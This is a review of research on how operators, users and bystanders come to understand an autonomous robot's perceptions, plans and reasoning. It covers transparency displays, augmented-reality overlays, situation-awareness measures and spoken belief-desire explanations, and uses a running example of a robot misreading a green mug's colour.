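# How operators and users understand an autonomous robot's picture of its situation

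## What it means to understand a robot's picture of its situation

An autonomous robot chooses its actions from an internal picture of its surroundings. It builds this picture from cameras and other sensors, and uses stored maps and predictions to fill in what the sensors miss. People who supervise the robot, live with it or pass it in a corridor see only its movements and whatever it displays or announces. Research on how they can form a correct idea of the robot's picture from this goes by several names, including transparency, explainability and understandability. It draws on robotics, the psychology of how people attribute thoughts to one another, and decades of work on pilots and military commanders.

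Suppose a user asks a home robot for a green mug that is in plain view on the kitchen counter. The robot drives to the kitchen, scans the counter with its camera and reports that there is no green mug. The camera may have missed the mug because of glare, the software may have detected it but labelled it blue, or the robot may have answered from a map it made the night before, when the mug wasn't there. The user can't tell which happened, and each problem has a different remedy: moving the mug out of the glare, asking for the blue one, or telling the robot to look again.

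Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *What's on Your Mind, NICO?*, describe nearly the same scene with a lemon. A user asks the humanoid robot NICO for the lemon. NICO agrees, then shows a surprised face and explains that it cannot identify the lemon. The user, who is sure there is a lemon on the table, asks what objects the robot does recognise. This is the right question, and how well a robot can answer it depends on how it stores what it has perceived.

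### What the picture contains

A robot's situation representation is everything it holds about its surroundings, its own state, its goal and what will happen next. In the mug example, this includes detections (a mug-shaped object on the counter, with a colour and a confidence score), a map of the kitchen, estimates of the robot's position and remaining battery, the goal of fetching something green and mug-shaped, and predictions, such as that the person by the sink will stay put. *From SLAM to Situational Awareness* (2021), a survey whose title refers to the technique of building a map while locating oneself on it, sorts these contents into perception, comprehension and projection. It favours a map in the form of a graph that records distances, what things are, and how places connect. Projection was the weakest layer in 2021 and worked well only with perfect data from the other two. The robot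 plans and predicts from its colour labels, so a wrong label can affect more than perception.

In an explicit representation, a person can look up each of these items. The object list might have a row reading "mug, blue, confidence 0.7, counter, two seconds ago", and the plan might be a sequence of named steps. A neural network may have no such row. For example, a vision-language-action policy is a network that turns camera images and a worded instruction directly into movements. If it represents the mug at all, it does so in a pattern of activity across many units, and there may be no single unit that stands for "mug" or "green".

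Most robots mix the two. Kerzel and colleagues treat this as the normal case and match the explanation to the component. Symbolic components can be explained in sentences, while neural ones need something like a saliency map, which highlights the regions of the camera image that most influenced the output. A saliency map could confirm that the region around the mug mattered, but not which colour the network assigned to it. Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, makes a similar distinction for decisions. A scripted decision can be traced to program logic, whereas a learned one may depend on differences between numbers that mean nothing to a user. Even a readable object list usually relies on a neural detector, so a person may be able to read that the robot has classified the mug as blue without knowing why.

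### Known, true and intended

People who want to understand a robot often confuse three questions: whether they know what the robot represents, whether that representation is true, and whether the resulting behaviour is what the designers intended. Small changes to the mug story can make the answer to any one of these no while the other two answers stay yes.

Suppose a yellow lamp leads the detector to label the mug blue. The user reads "blue mug, counter" on the robot's screen and now knows exactly what the robot represents. The robot also behaves as its designers intended, since they wanted it to report an empty search instead of fetching the wrong thing. The only error is in the representation, which the user understands even though it is false.

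Suppose the list includes a green mug in the right place, but the robot turns away from the counter because it was designed to take the wider route round the table. The user wrongly concludes that the robot has missed the mug and gets up to fetch it, even though the robot's representation is true and it is behaving as designed.

The robot might also report no green mug even though its list is right and the user can see that it is right, because a rule left over from testing discards every object within ten centimetres of an edge. Neither a better camera nor a better display would help.

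Intelligibility is the degree to which a person can correctly say what a robot represents and intends and can predict what it will do. It covers only the person's knowledge of the robot, but it helps indirectly in judging whether the robot's picture is accurate and whether the robot is working as designed. A user who reads "blue mug" can look at the counter and spot the error, because the user knows both what the robot represents and what is in the kitchen. Spotting a departure from the design requires knowledge of the design, which users rarely have and which designers have but can't apply because they aren't there to observe the robot.

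### Understanding as a distance

Hellström and Bensch (2018), in *Understandable Robots*, give a formal definition of understanding that several later groups adopted. Under this definition, one agent understands another to the extent that it knows enough about the other's "state of mind" to interact with it successfully. State of mind includes desires, knowledge, beliefs, emotions, perceptions, capabilities and limitations, as well as intentions. The mug example shows why knowing the intention is not enough, because the user has just supplied the robot's intention but does not know its perceptions or limitations.

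In their notation $M_R$ is the robot's state of mind and $M_H$ the human's. Inside $M_H$ sits $m_R$, the human's model of the robot, and inside $M_R$ sits $m_H$, the robot's model of the human. The human's understanding of the robot is then

$$|M_R - m_R|$$

and a small value means good understanding (strictly, the expression measures misunderstanding). A communicative action is anything an agent does in order to increase the other's knowledge of its state of mind. Kumar (2022), in *Understandable Robots*, a doctoral proposal that Bensch co-supervised, gives a simple case. A robot stops for an obstacle on the floor, a bystander expects it to keep moving, and the robot flashes a red light to close the gap. The light closes only part of it, one might add: the bystander learns that the robot is stopping and can only guess at the reason.

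Hellström and Bensch also describe a harder case, in which an autonomous car detects a pedestrian nearing the road and decides not to slow down. Because the pedestrian steps out anyway, the car's software infers that the pedestrian expects it to brake. This conflicts with the car's plan, so the car honks and flashes its headlights. A robot can't directly inspect $m_R$, the person's model of it, so in practice it reduces the gap between its own state and its estimate of that model. If the home robot's software assumes the user already knows the map is from last night, the robot has no reason to mention it.

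They mostly leave it to each application to decide how to quantify the gap and how large it must be before the robot should communicate. For a robotic forklift that projects its path onto the floor, one option is to treat the gap as always too large and project all the time. Another is to treat it as too large only when the forklift's path and the extrapolated path of a nearby person would collide.

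Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, do supply a number. They write $P_R$ for the robot's model and $P_R^H$ for its estimate of the user's model of it, and measure the distance between them as a cross-entropy:

$$H(P_R, P_R^H) = -\log P_R^H(\pi_R \mid b_R) - \log P_R^H(b_R)$$

Here $b_R$ is the robot's actual belief and goal, and $\pi_R$ is its actual plan. The sum is zero when the estimated user would give both a probability of one, and it grows as the estimated user finds them less likely. In the mug example, suppose the robot estimates that its user gives equal weight to the three explanations (missed, misnamed, old map) and would know what to expect under each. The plan term is then zero and the belief term is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. If the robot then announces that it has found a blue mug, the estimated user settles on the right explanation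 and the sum falls to zero.

The formula doesn't refer to the world, so the distance can be zero even when the robot is badly mistaken, as it is about the green mug. Persiani and Hellström also hold the robot's beliefs fixed and leave out how its sensors form them, which is where the error about the mug began. They assume, too, that the user's model has the same form as the robot's own. If a user doesn't know that the robot keeps a map, an announcement about the map's age corrects nothing in the user's model, and the robot's estimate of the distance can reach zero while the real misunderstanding remains.

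### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a robot perceives and knows, what its goals are, and what it can do. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by an expert committee in the United States, distinguishes this slowly changing model from the situation model, which a person keeps updating as events unfold. For example, knowing that a robot redraws its map every night is part of the mental model. A person needs that knowledge to work out that the map is out of date right now because they moved the mug at breakfast, which is part of the situation model. The committee expects many mismatches between people and AI systems, because the two have very different sensors and will probably interpret what they sense through quite different models.

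*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) uses the term "perceptual belief" for what a robot takes to be true of nearby objects and events based on its perception. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke argue that explaining a robot depends on people's ability to attribute such beliefs to it correctly, and that most people don't know enough about robot senses to do so. If they are right, an explanation can be accurate and still fail. For example, "I found no green mug" can be a faithful report but mislead anyone who assumes that the robot's camera distinguishes colours as human eyes do.

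The standard account of moment-to-moment understanding is situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the elements in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A user watching the robot at the counter reaches the first level by noticing that the screen lists a blue mug. They reach the second by realising that the robot has misnamed the colour, so its report is no evidence that the mug is missing, and the third by expecting the robot to leave and search the living room next. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) uses the levels to define three kinds of explanation, which cover the current state of the world, the agent's current decision-making, and whatever lets the user predict its future behaviour.

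Awareness of the robot is separate from awareness of the environment. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a comparison of augmented-reality and mobile displays for people working with robots, observes that earlier work mostly measured awareness of the robot and paid little attention to awareness of the environment. A display could therefore seem successful because people watch the robot more closely, even if they know no more about the room than before. In the mug example, a user who is absorbed in the robot's object list and never looks up at the counter will not catch the false entry.

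### Who needs to know what

By definition, understanding requires enough knowledge to interact successfully, and how much is enough depends on the interaction. A bystander crossing the kitchen needs to know whether the robot is about to back away from the counter, but has no interest in colour labels. The user needs to know what the robot has detected and what would fix the problem. An operator supervising several such robots remotely first needs to know which of them is in difficulty, which can be hard to see. Walker points out that a robot that has finished its task looks the same from outside as one that is briefly waiting, so even a simple indicator light is useful. Designers need reasons, and they need to foresee how a change made for this kitchen will work in other kitchens.

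Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, would give everyday users simplified explanations and developers detailed ones. This is sensible, but it assumes that people stay in one category. Walker's list of roles is longer (supervisors, people who select the robot's actions by hand, bystanders, teammates, mechanics, and "adapters" who make lasting changes to its behaviour), and in a home one person may move through several of them in quick succession. Someone idly watching the robot may step in when it wanders into an off-limits room, then change its settings so that it won't do so again. A display designed for idle watching would give that person too little detail for changing the settings.

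Walker also remarks that a robot's creator, at least for a short period, has a conception of its behaviour that matches reality precisely. This seems right for a scripted robot but is hard to accept for one whose behaviour comes from training, because its creator wrote only the training procedure. Designers of learned robots are in some ways in the same position as users, who have to watch the robot and guess how it will behave.

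### How researchers measure it

The most direct test of understanding is prediction. Thellman and Ziemke showed people videos of a robot about to point at one of two containers and recorded where they looked before its arm moved. An early glance at one arm shows what the viewer thinks the robot knows, without a questionnaire that might suggest answers. The drawback is missing data, since in one warm-up trial only 22 of 60 participants glanced at either arm in time. Rossi, Coppola and colleagues developed another test because the field had no agreed way to assess whether people can interpret a robot's behaviour. In *A Metric for ToM in HRI*, they have people arrange short video clips of a robot's actions in a logical order, a task they validated with 86 people.

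In another method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the task, blanks the display and asks factual questions at three levels, covering what is happening, what it means and what comes next. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* used three questions per level, each with two to four possible answers. Someone guessing at all nine would get between two and five right on average, so detecting modest differences between groups requires large samples. The freeze is also highly intrusive, according to the same paper.

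Ratings are cheaper. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out the most popular one, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, in which people answer ten questions about themselves after a trial. The score is

$$S_{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

where $U$ is how well they feel they understood the situation, $D$ the demand on their attention and $S$ the attention they had to spare. A user who is calmly certain that the robot went by an old map, when in fact it misread the colour, would score very well. The paper regards the two techniques as complementary, SART for personal perceptions and SAGAT for factual awareness. That is fair, so long as nobody reports the first as though it were the second.

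Researchers can also test understanding by watching whether people can fix a robot's errors. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, had a robot arm sort cubes by the code printed on them and planted two errors, a cube whose code was not in the database and a cube out of reach. The robot first announced only that an error had occurred, and participants could then ask what was wrong and why. Five of the ten participants fixed the error with one version of the dialogue, and eight did with a version that gave fuller reasons. A difference of three people in a group of ten is only weak evidence. The dialogues also told people what to do (swap the cube, move it inside the square), so a participant could succeed by following instructions without understanding what the robot had detected.

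Each of these tests needs an answer key, and the choice of key determines which of the three questions the test addresses. Experimenters check answers about the mug's colour against the mug itself, but they check answers about what colour the robot has recorded against the robot's object list, where "blue" is correct. If the robot uses an explicit representation, they can read that list from its records. A robot that runs on a neural network may have no such list, so experimenters instead ask users what the robot will do. Correct predictions are weaker evidence of understanding, because people can predict that the robot will come back without the mug and still be wrong about the reason.

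### Four views of how to get there

Researchers disagree about how best to help a person understand why a robot reports that there is no green mug. Some think the robot should show its representation, on a screen or projected into the room, so that the user can see the words "blue mug" and compare them with the counter. Others think it should give its reasons in words, which Mazzola and colleagues call explainability, because a person with a question mostly wants an answer rather than a display. A third view is that the robot should behave as people already expect, with movements that reveal its goal early and plans that match those its users would have made, so that it seldom needs to explain itself. A fourth is that designers should read the robot's neural network directly, because displays, explanations and familiar behaviour can all fail to reflect what actually produced the action.

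## The case for showing people what the robot perceives and plans

Much of the research on displaying a robot's representation of its situation started from a basic problem in rescue work. Workers steering out-of-sight robots through rubble often couldn't tell where the robot was or what it was stuck on.

Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, recorded five operators driving small tracked robots into the remains of a partly collapsed warehouse during a 16-hour disaster drill in November 2001. The operator's screen showed little beyond the robot's camera picture. The researchers sorted the operators' 272 remarks to teammates by topic. They found that 54 per cent were about working out the current situation: 38 per cent about the robot's own condition and position, 13 per cent about its surroundings, and 3 per cent about how the camera picture fitted with what the operator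 already knew. Only 21 per cent were about where to drive, and 16 per cent about how to search. The robots stood still for almost half the time. The sample was small, and the trainees had had only 20 minutes of instruction in rescue robots.

More practised operators had similar trouble. Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, studied 12 runs by the three best teams at a robot rescue competition and counted 52 incidents in which a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or the arena. They attributed all of them to the operator's poor awareness of the robot's location, status or surroundings. That result is less striking given that the other categories in their scheme, such as awareness between teammates, hardly applied to a lone operator with a remote control. The details are more persuasive. Operators realised that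 a robot was stuck because the video had stopped changing or they could hear its motors revving. One team's operator got through very tight gaps by turning the camera to look at the robot's front wheels.

### From the camera picture to the robot's map

When a robot makes some decisions itself instead of only following a joystick, its operator also has to know what it is reacting to, and video can be a poor guide to that. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a robot with collision-avoidance software approaching a doorway. The door frame leaves the camera's view well before the robot reaches it, so the operator, who can already see the next room, thinks the robot is through. But the robot is relying on its range sensors, not the video, and they still detect the frame. It stops and won't continue, for no reason the operator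 can see.

Bruemmer and colleagues replaced the video with the robot's own map, shown as a three-dimensional scene. They gave 64 visitors to a science centre three minutes each to explore a maze by remote control, half with video and half with the 3-D map. The two groups explored about the same area. The map group moved the joystick 14 per cent less, and their joysticks vibrated 11.0 times on average, against 14.3 in the video group. The joystick vibrated only when someone pushed towards an obstacle for which the robot had already stopped, so the count roughly measures how often the operator didn't understand the robot. The map also needed about a fiftieth of the bandwidth that the video did, which matters underground.

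Operators do want video, though, if only to recognise a victim. In *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007) combined video with a map. Their software lays the map on the floor of a virtual room, raises each obstacle to a standard height and places a scale model of the robot at its estimated position. The live video appears on a panel in front of the model. The panel turns with the camera, so a wall in the video roughly lines up with the same wall on the map. The operator sees the scene from just above and behind the model.

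One study compared a screen that combined video, a map and the robot's position in a single view with a conventional screen that showed them in separate windows. Of 30 people who explored a simulated room with separate windows, 17 got the robot stuck and never finished, compared with 9 of 30 who used the combined view. Among those who finished, people using the combined view were 34 per cent faster and had about a third as many collisions. When other participants searched a real building for hidden objects, the combined view didn't help them find more objects or finish sooner, so it seems to help mostly with steering.

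### What a screen should show: the SAT model

A map shows an operator where the robot thinks it and the walls are, but not why it prefers one route to another. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out what else an interface should include. Its model, usually shortened to SAT, specifies what information about the robot belongs at each of the three levels of situation awareness.

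Suppose a supply robot has to reach a squad on the far side of a hill, and it chooses the long road around the hill instead of the short track over it.

Level 1 covers the robot's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. The screen would show a map with the robot's position, remaining fuel and destination. The road would appear as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator approves it.

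Level 2 shows the robot's reasoning and the constraints it considered. On the map, the track might carry a hazard icon because rough ground could overheat the robot, while a green eye on the road marks a clear line of sight. A blue phone mast icon means the robot lacks information about signal strength there. Beside the map, a grid of blocks represents the fuel tank, with a red line at the reserve, so the operator can see whether either route would use reserve fuel.

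Level 3 covers what the robot predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are. The screen might show an arrival time for each route and a margin around the planned path that widens where the robot is less certain to stay on it. A colour-coded list could rate the information behind the predictions, with yellow for a weather report that is several hours old.

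The case for displays looks strongest at the second level. An operator who knows that engineers levelled the track last week can tell from the hazard icon that the robot's picture of the ground is out of date. Without the icon, the long route may look sensible or odd, and the operator has nothing to check it against. The display helps even if the robot hasn't detected its own mistake, because it shows the robot's assumptions to someone who knows they are wrong.

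Chen and colleagues don't require all three levels at once, because an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also insist that a good display should not be expected to raise trust, since trust should fall if the display reveals that a robot is unreliable. They want operators to accept the robot's plan when it is sound and override it when it isn't, and they consider distrusting a good plan as much a failure as accepting a bad one.

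The 2014 report is a design framework with worked examples, and it asked other researchers to test such displays. Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who are proponents of the framework, summarized the later experiments in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017). They reported that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent, and also saw transparent agents as more trustworthy. In the two studies that *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes, trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the screen also showed uncertainty. That fits the prediction that trust needn't keep climbing, but it doesn't show whether people trusted the agents when trust was warranted. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revises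 the model to include information flowing from the person to the agent.

### Drawing on the world instead of a screen

Augmented-reality glasses can draw the information on a robot's map onto the room itself, so people sharing the room with the robot don't have to look down at the map. The glasses can label each object, show the robot's planned path along the floor, or mark the edges of what its camera can see.

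In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) tested four markers that show people the edges of a robot's view. The camera of their humanoid robot, Pepper, covers only about 54 degrees from side to side, far less than a person sees. The markers were deeper eye sockets, blocks beside the eyes, blocks that stretch from the eyes down to the table, and blocks that stand on the table where the robot's view ends. In an assembly task, 41 people judged whether the robot could see particular objects. They were more accurate with any of the markers than with none, and most accurate with the blocks on the table, although these took them longer. The blocks show only where the camera reaches, so the robot may still fail to recognise a mug that stands well inside them.

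Researchers have designed windscreen displays that show passengers in driverless cars much more of the car's representation. The display used in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) has a layer for each stage of the car's processing. A colour overlay on the street shows what the car has detected and how it has classified it. Symbols on pedestrians show what the car predicts they will do. Lines on the road show where it predicts other vehicles will go, and another line shows its own planned path.

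Not every layer helps. In earlier experiments that Colley and colleagues review, showing the car's own planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users made watching more mentally demanding. A symbol for the car's uncertainty raised trust in one study, but in another it lowered trust and led people to take the wheel sooner. Because people differ, Colley and colleagues had an algorithm adjust 16 settings, such as the size and transparency of each layer, according to each participant's ratings. Over three days, 74 people watched simulated drives online, and the displays that the algorithm kept adjusting scored better on trust, perceived safety and predictability.

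All of these are ratings. Intelligibility requires that a passenger can tell which pedestrian the car has missed, and nobody tested that. An algorithm that optimises for comfort might even select a display that leaves out the detections a passenger would find worrying. That display would score very well but make it harder for passengers to catch errors.

### Watching a robot choose its actions

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) is the best early test of what people actually understood. The study concerned people who come across a robot unprepared, so participants received no training and no explanation of the display.

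The robot, R5, was a cheap tracked vehicle that wandered around a pen looking for people. Its plan consisted of six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that triggered it: sleep, protect its motors, scan ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid a nearby obstacle and roam. For example, when its heat sensor picked up a possible person near an obstacle, the drive to detect a human took over from roaming. The robot then moved about and flashed coloured lights to encourage the person to walk around in front of it, which would confirm the detection. Someone who didn't know the plan would see the vehicle stop roaming and start flashing without knowing why.

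The display showed the robot's drives as labelled boxes and lit up each one as it became active. The planning software reported every step directly to the display as it ran, so there was little doubt that the lit box showed which drive was steering the robot.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video online; 22 saw only the robot, and 23 also saw the display. Wortham and colleagues had matched the groups, mainly on gender and the number of programmers. Afterwards, participants explained in their own words what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. Wortham and colleagues dropped the question about stopping from the total because it proved ambiguous, which left a maximum of 6.

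The second experiment took place at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adults watched the live robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor beside the pen showed the display during some periods and was off during others.

| | Video, no display | Video, display | Live, no display | Live, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanations (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
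| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in accuracy is large, at nearly a standard deviation in both experiments, and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). The two settings were quite different, which makes the result more credible. In the video experiment, people with the display gave much better explanations but were hardly more likely to say they understood what the robot was trying to do. This is another reason to be wary of studies that only ask people how well they understood.

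An average of about 3.5 out of 6 is still not very good. Wortham and colleagues note that many people who had the display still understood the robot poorly, and they quote some wild guesses from participants with degrees in science or engineering. One thought the robot was mapping the area in 3-D and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture, and a third that it was looking for certain colours. The pen did contain a bucket and a picture, and people seem to have based their explanations on whatever objects they saw there. The scores also varied more with the display than without it (a standard deviation of about 2.1 against 1.4), so the display probably helped some viewers a great deal and others barely at all.

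The experiment provides only limited evidence that participants understood how the robot makes decisions. One box was labelled "Detect Human", which goes a long way towards answering the question about the robot's task. A display is meant to tell people such things, but Wortham and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict what the robot would do next or in a different room. Participants may therefore have connected labels with movements without learning how the drives compete for control.

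### Adding a screen to speech and gesture

The alternative in Bristol was a robot that did not explain itself. A robot can also show what it has understood as people do, by repeating a request or by looking or pointing at the object. In *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency*, Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak asked whether a screen adds anything to these behaviours.

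Participants used speech and pointing to ask a two-armed robot in a furnished room to do tasks such as picking up a cup or cleaning a chair. In the baseline condition, the robot relied on human-like cues. It said what it had inferred the person wanted, asked if that was correct, and turned its head and pointed towards the object. In the second condition, it did the same while a screen showed its 3-D view of the room, with a coloured patch and a number on every object and surface it had detected. Cursors marked its estimate of where the person was pointing, and text beside the view showed the exact words it had heard and the command it had inferred. The third condition showed the same picture in a virtual-reality headset.

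Twenty people gave the same 15 commands in each condition. With the screen, they gave more accurate commands, in less time and with fewer words. The headset brought no clear gain on these measures. One participant's comment shows how the screen helped. The robot had heard "dust" as "does", so it found no verb in the command. Without the screen, it would only have announced that it hadn't heard an action word, which would have given the speaker no idea what to change. People also adapted to the robot's way of sorting the room. Twelve of the 20 referred to something by its number at least once while using the screen, as in "Pick up object 72". They also pointed more usefully because they could see where their pointing landed, and pointing contributed to about 30 per cent of commands with the screen, compared with about 10 per cent in the baseline condition.

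When the experimenters switched the screen off for the last five commands, the gains disappeared. Seeing what the robot perceived for ten commands had evidently not taught people enough to do without the screen. It showed them what the robot had just heard and seen, but it did little to improve their lasting mental model of the robot, although most of them believed it had helped.

The fixed order of the conditions is a weakness. The baseline always came first, because seeing the screen could have affected how people later performed without it. To separate the screen's effect from practice, Perlmutter and colleagues assumed that people improve by the same percentage between the first and second sessions as between the second and third. Beginners often learn most at the start. If these participants did, the correction is too small, and some of the improvement attributed to the screen came from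 practice. But the benefit of practice should have remained after the screen was gone, and none appeared in the last five commands.

Eleven participants liked the screen best, one chose the headset, and eight preferred the robot with no display, but ten ranked the robot with no display last. The eight who preferred it had tended to make little use of the numbers and cursors.

### Clutter, attention and expertise

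Proponents of displays accept that more information takes more effort to read. Chen and colleagues expect an operator's workload to rise with transparency unless the design counteracts this. They suggest doing the arithmetic for the operator and using pictures instead of tables. There is some evidence that this can work. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) tested SAT displays for a robot that accompanies soldiers and detected no difference in workload between fuller and sparer displays.

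The layout of information may matter as much as the quantity. In one of Nielsen and colleagues' simulated mazes, people using separate windows were slower with both map and video than with the map alone. In the combined view, adding the video did no harm. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that the map and video competed for people's attention when shown separately. If they are right, some complaints about clutter are really about splitting information across windows.

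The worry that people will watch the display instead of the world is harder to answer. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* tested this with 30 people who worked alongside a robot dog in a cluttered room staged as a collapsed building. Half wore augmented-reality glasses, which drew a red ball above the robot, visible through obstacles, and red arrows along the next 4.5 metres of its path. The other half had the same information on a phone. The experimenters froze the task three times to ask questions. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, against 7 of the 15 with phones. But despite the arrows, people with glasses were no better than those with phones at saying where the robot would go next. They also did no better on any of nine questions about their surroundings, including a toy car that crossed their path and a stranger who walked in.

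Eye tracking suggests why. The glasses freed people from looking at a map, but they turned that attention to the graphics rather than the room. They also felt less distracted than the phone users. The experiment found no sign that the glasses improved general awareness, though with 15 people in each group it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Neither display marked the car or the stranger. A display that marked moving hazards might have done better, but only for hazards the robot had detected, which are the ones it least needs a human partner to notice.

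Some displays make sense only to their designers. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that shows five kinds of evidence about a system's trustworthiness in panels of different colours and positions. They doubt that anyone could quickly recall what all the combinations mean, and point out that two quite different states could look almost the same. The usual remedy is to show less at first. Wortham and colleagues hid the lower branches of their robot's plan, and concluded that lay observers and technical specialists need different levels of detail. A home robot could show "blue mug" to everyone and display the confidence scores only when a user taps for more detail.

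This works well for R5 because programmers wrote and named its drives. For a robot that runs on a neural network, designers would first have to build something that translates the network's activity into words or pictures, and then check whether those reflect what causes the robot's actions.

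## The case for having the robot give its reasons in words

If a robot comes back without the green mug, its user will probably ask why before looking for a display. A spoken answer can give just the relevant entry from the robot's object list, and it also works for people who can't see a screen.

People explain one another's actions by what the other person believed, wanted and intended, which psychologists call folk psychology. In 2017 the human-robot interaction researcher Maartje de Graaf and the psychologist Bertram Malle argued that robots should explain their actions in the same terms, because people already interpret machines this way and will expect explanations to match. Miller (2017) makes a similar case in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, after surveying more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller complains that most AI researchers rely on their own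 intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who understand a system best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

In a well-known 1944 experiment, people attributed beliefs and desires to simple moving shapes, and *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, 2025) reports a similar tendency with self-driving cars. This is good evidence that people habitually explain behavior this way, but it doesn't show that they understand a robot better when it talks about itself in these terms. They might just find it more natural to listen to.

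### Causes, reasons and contrasts

Malle's theory, as Miller presents it, starts with whether behaviour was intended. People explain unintended behaviour by its causes, such as a wet floor that made someone slip. They usually explain intended behaviour by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on. They may also mention what shaped those reasons, such as personality, or what made the action possible. A robot that follows this scheme needs software that can tell its intended actions from accidents and match the explanation to each, according to Thellman and de Graaf in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*.

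Suppose a yellow lamp has led the robot to label the green mug blue. A cause explanation would be "The yellow light made my colour detector label the mug blue." This would help the user, who could switch off the lamp and ask again. But the robot usually can't give this explanation, because software that could detect the light's effect on the colour would probably have corrected the label.

A reason explanation would be "You wanted a green mug, and the only mug I found on the counter is blue." The robot can say this because its program stored the goal and the label it gave the mug, and used both to choose what to do. The explanation is accurate about the robot even though the mug is green, and it lets the user spot the mistake. Such an explanation would help less if the mistake came from a rule left over from testing that discards objects near an edge. The rule is neither a goal nor a belief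 about the kitchen, so an explanation of goals and beliefs would leave it out.

Miller thinks the most important lesson for AI is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why something happened instead of something else they expected, even if they don't mention the alternative. Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If the user expected the robot to bring the mug in plain view, a contrastive explanation is "Because that one is blue, and you asked for a green one." If the user expected the robot to search the living room too, the colour is irrelevant and the answer might be "Because you told me to look in the kitchen." A user who remembers that the robot found the same mug yesterday needs to hear what has changed since.

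A contrastive answer can be short because it covers only the difference between what happened and the alternative the person has in mind, but it is hard to work out which alternative that is. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle tries to merge into its path. The self-driving car could have slowed down smoothly, or kept its speed on the assumption that the other driver would yield. A passenger who asks why it braked might be thinking of either alternative, and a true explanation could be useless if it addresses the wrong one. Miller suggests that software could infer the alternative from what would normally have happened, or from the person's gaze and gestures.

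### Building an explanation from a program

A robot can produce reasons most easily when its program already contains beliefs and goals. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores statements about the world as beliefs and the results it should achieve as desires or goals. It also has a library of plans. Each plan lists the event that triggers it, the conditions under which it applies, and a series of steps, some of which may be smaller plans. When an event matches a plan's trigger and the stored beliefs satisfy its conditions, the program adopts the plan as an intention.

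Simple algorithms can turn this into an explanation. Miller describes three from earlier research, which give the goal of an action, the condition that made it possible, or the action that comes next. People's preferences depended on the situation. Giving the goal worked well when a single action was enough to achieve it, but in a longer sequence people also valued hearing what would come next.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) adds a way to decide when the robot should speak. In its example, a user asks a robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the user expects it to fetch the cups first. Instead, it goes to open the dishwasher first, because it can't open the door with its hands full.

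To detect surprises like this, the program keeps a set $N(a)$ for each action $a$, containing the actions a user would expect next. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the program triggers an explanation and adds the action to the set, so that the robot doesn't explain the same step twice. Designers can start with empty sets, in which case the robot explains every new step once, or fill them with obvious next actions, such as going through a door after opening it. They can also keep separate sets for different users, since someone who didn't hear the order will find more of the robot's behaviour surprising.

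To choose the content, the program gathers the conditions that led it to adopt its current plan and the larger plans that this one serves. It then looks for the first remaining step that will change any of these conditions. In the example, the relevant condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and the step that changes it is opening the door. The program selects that condition and the steps from the surprising action up to the one that changes the condition. In words, this becomes "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it."

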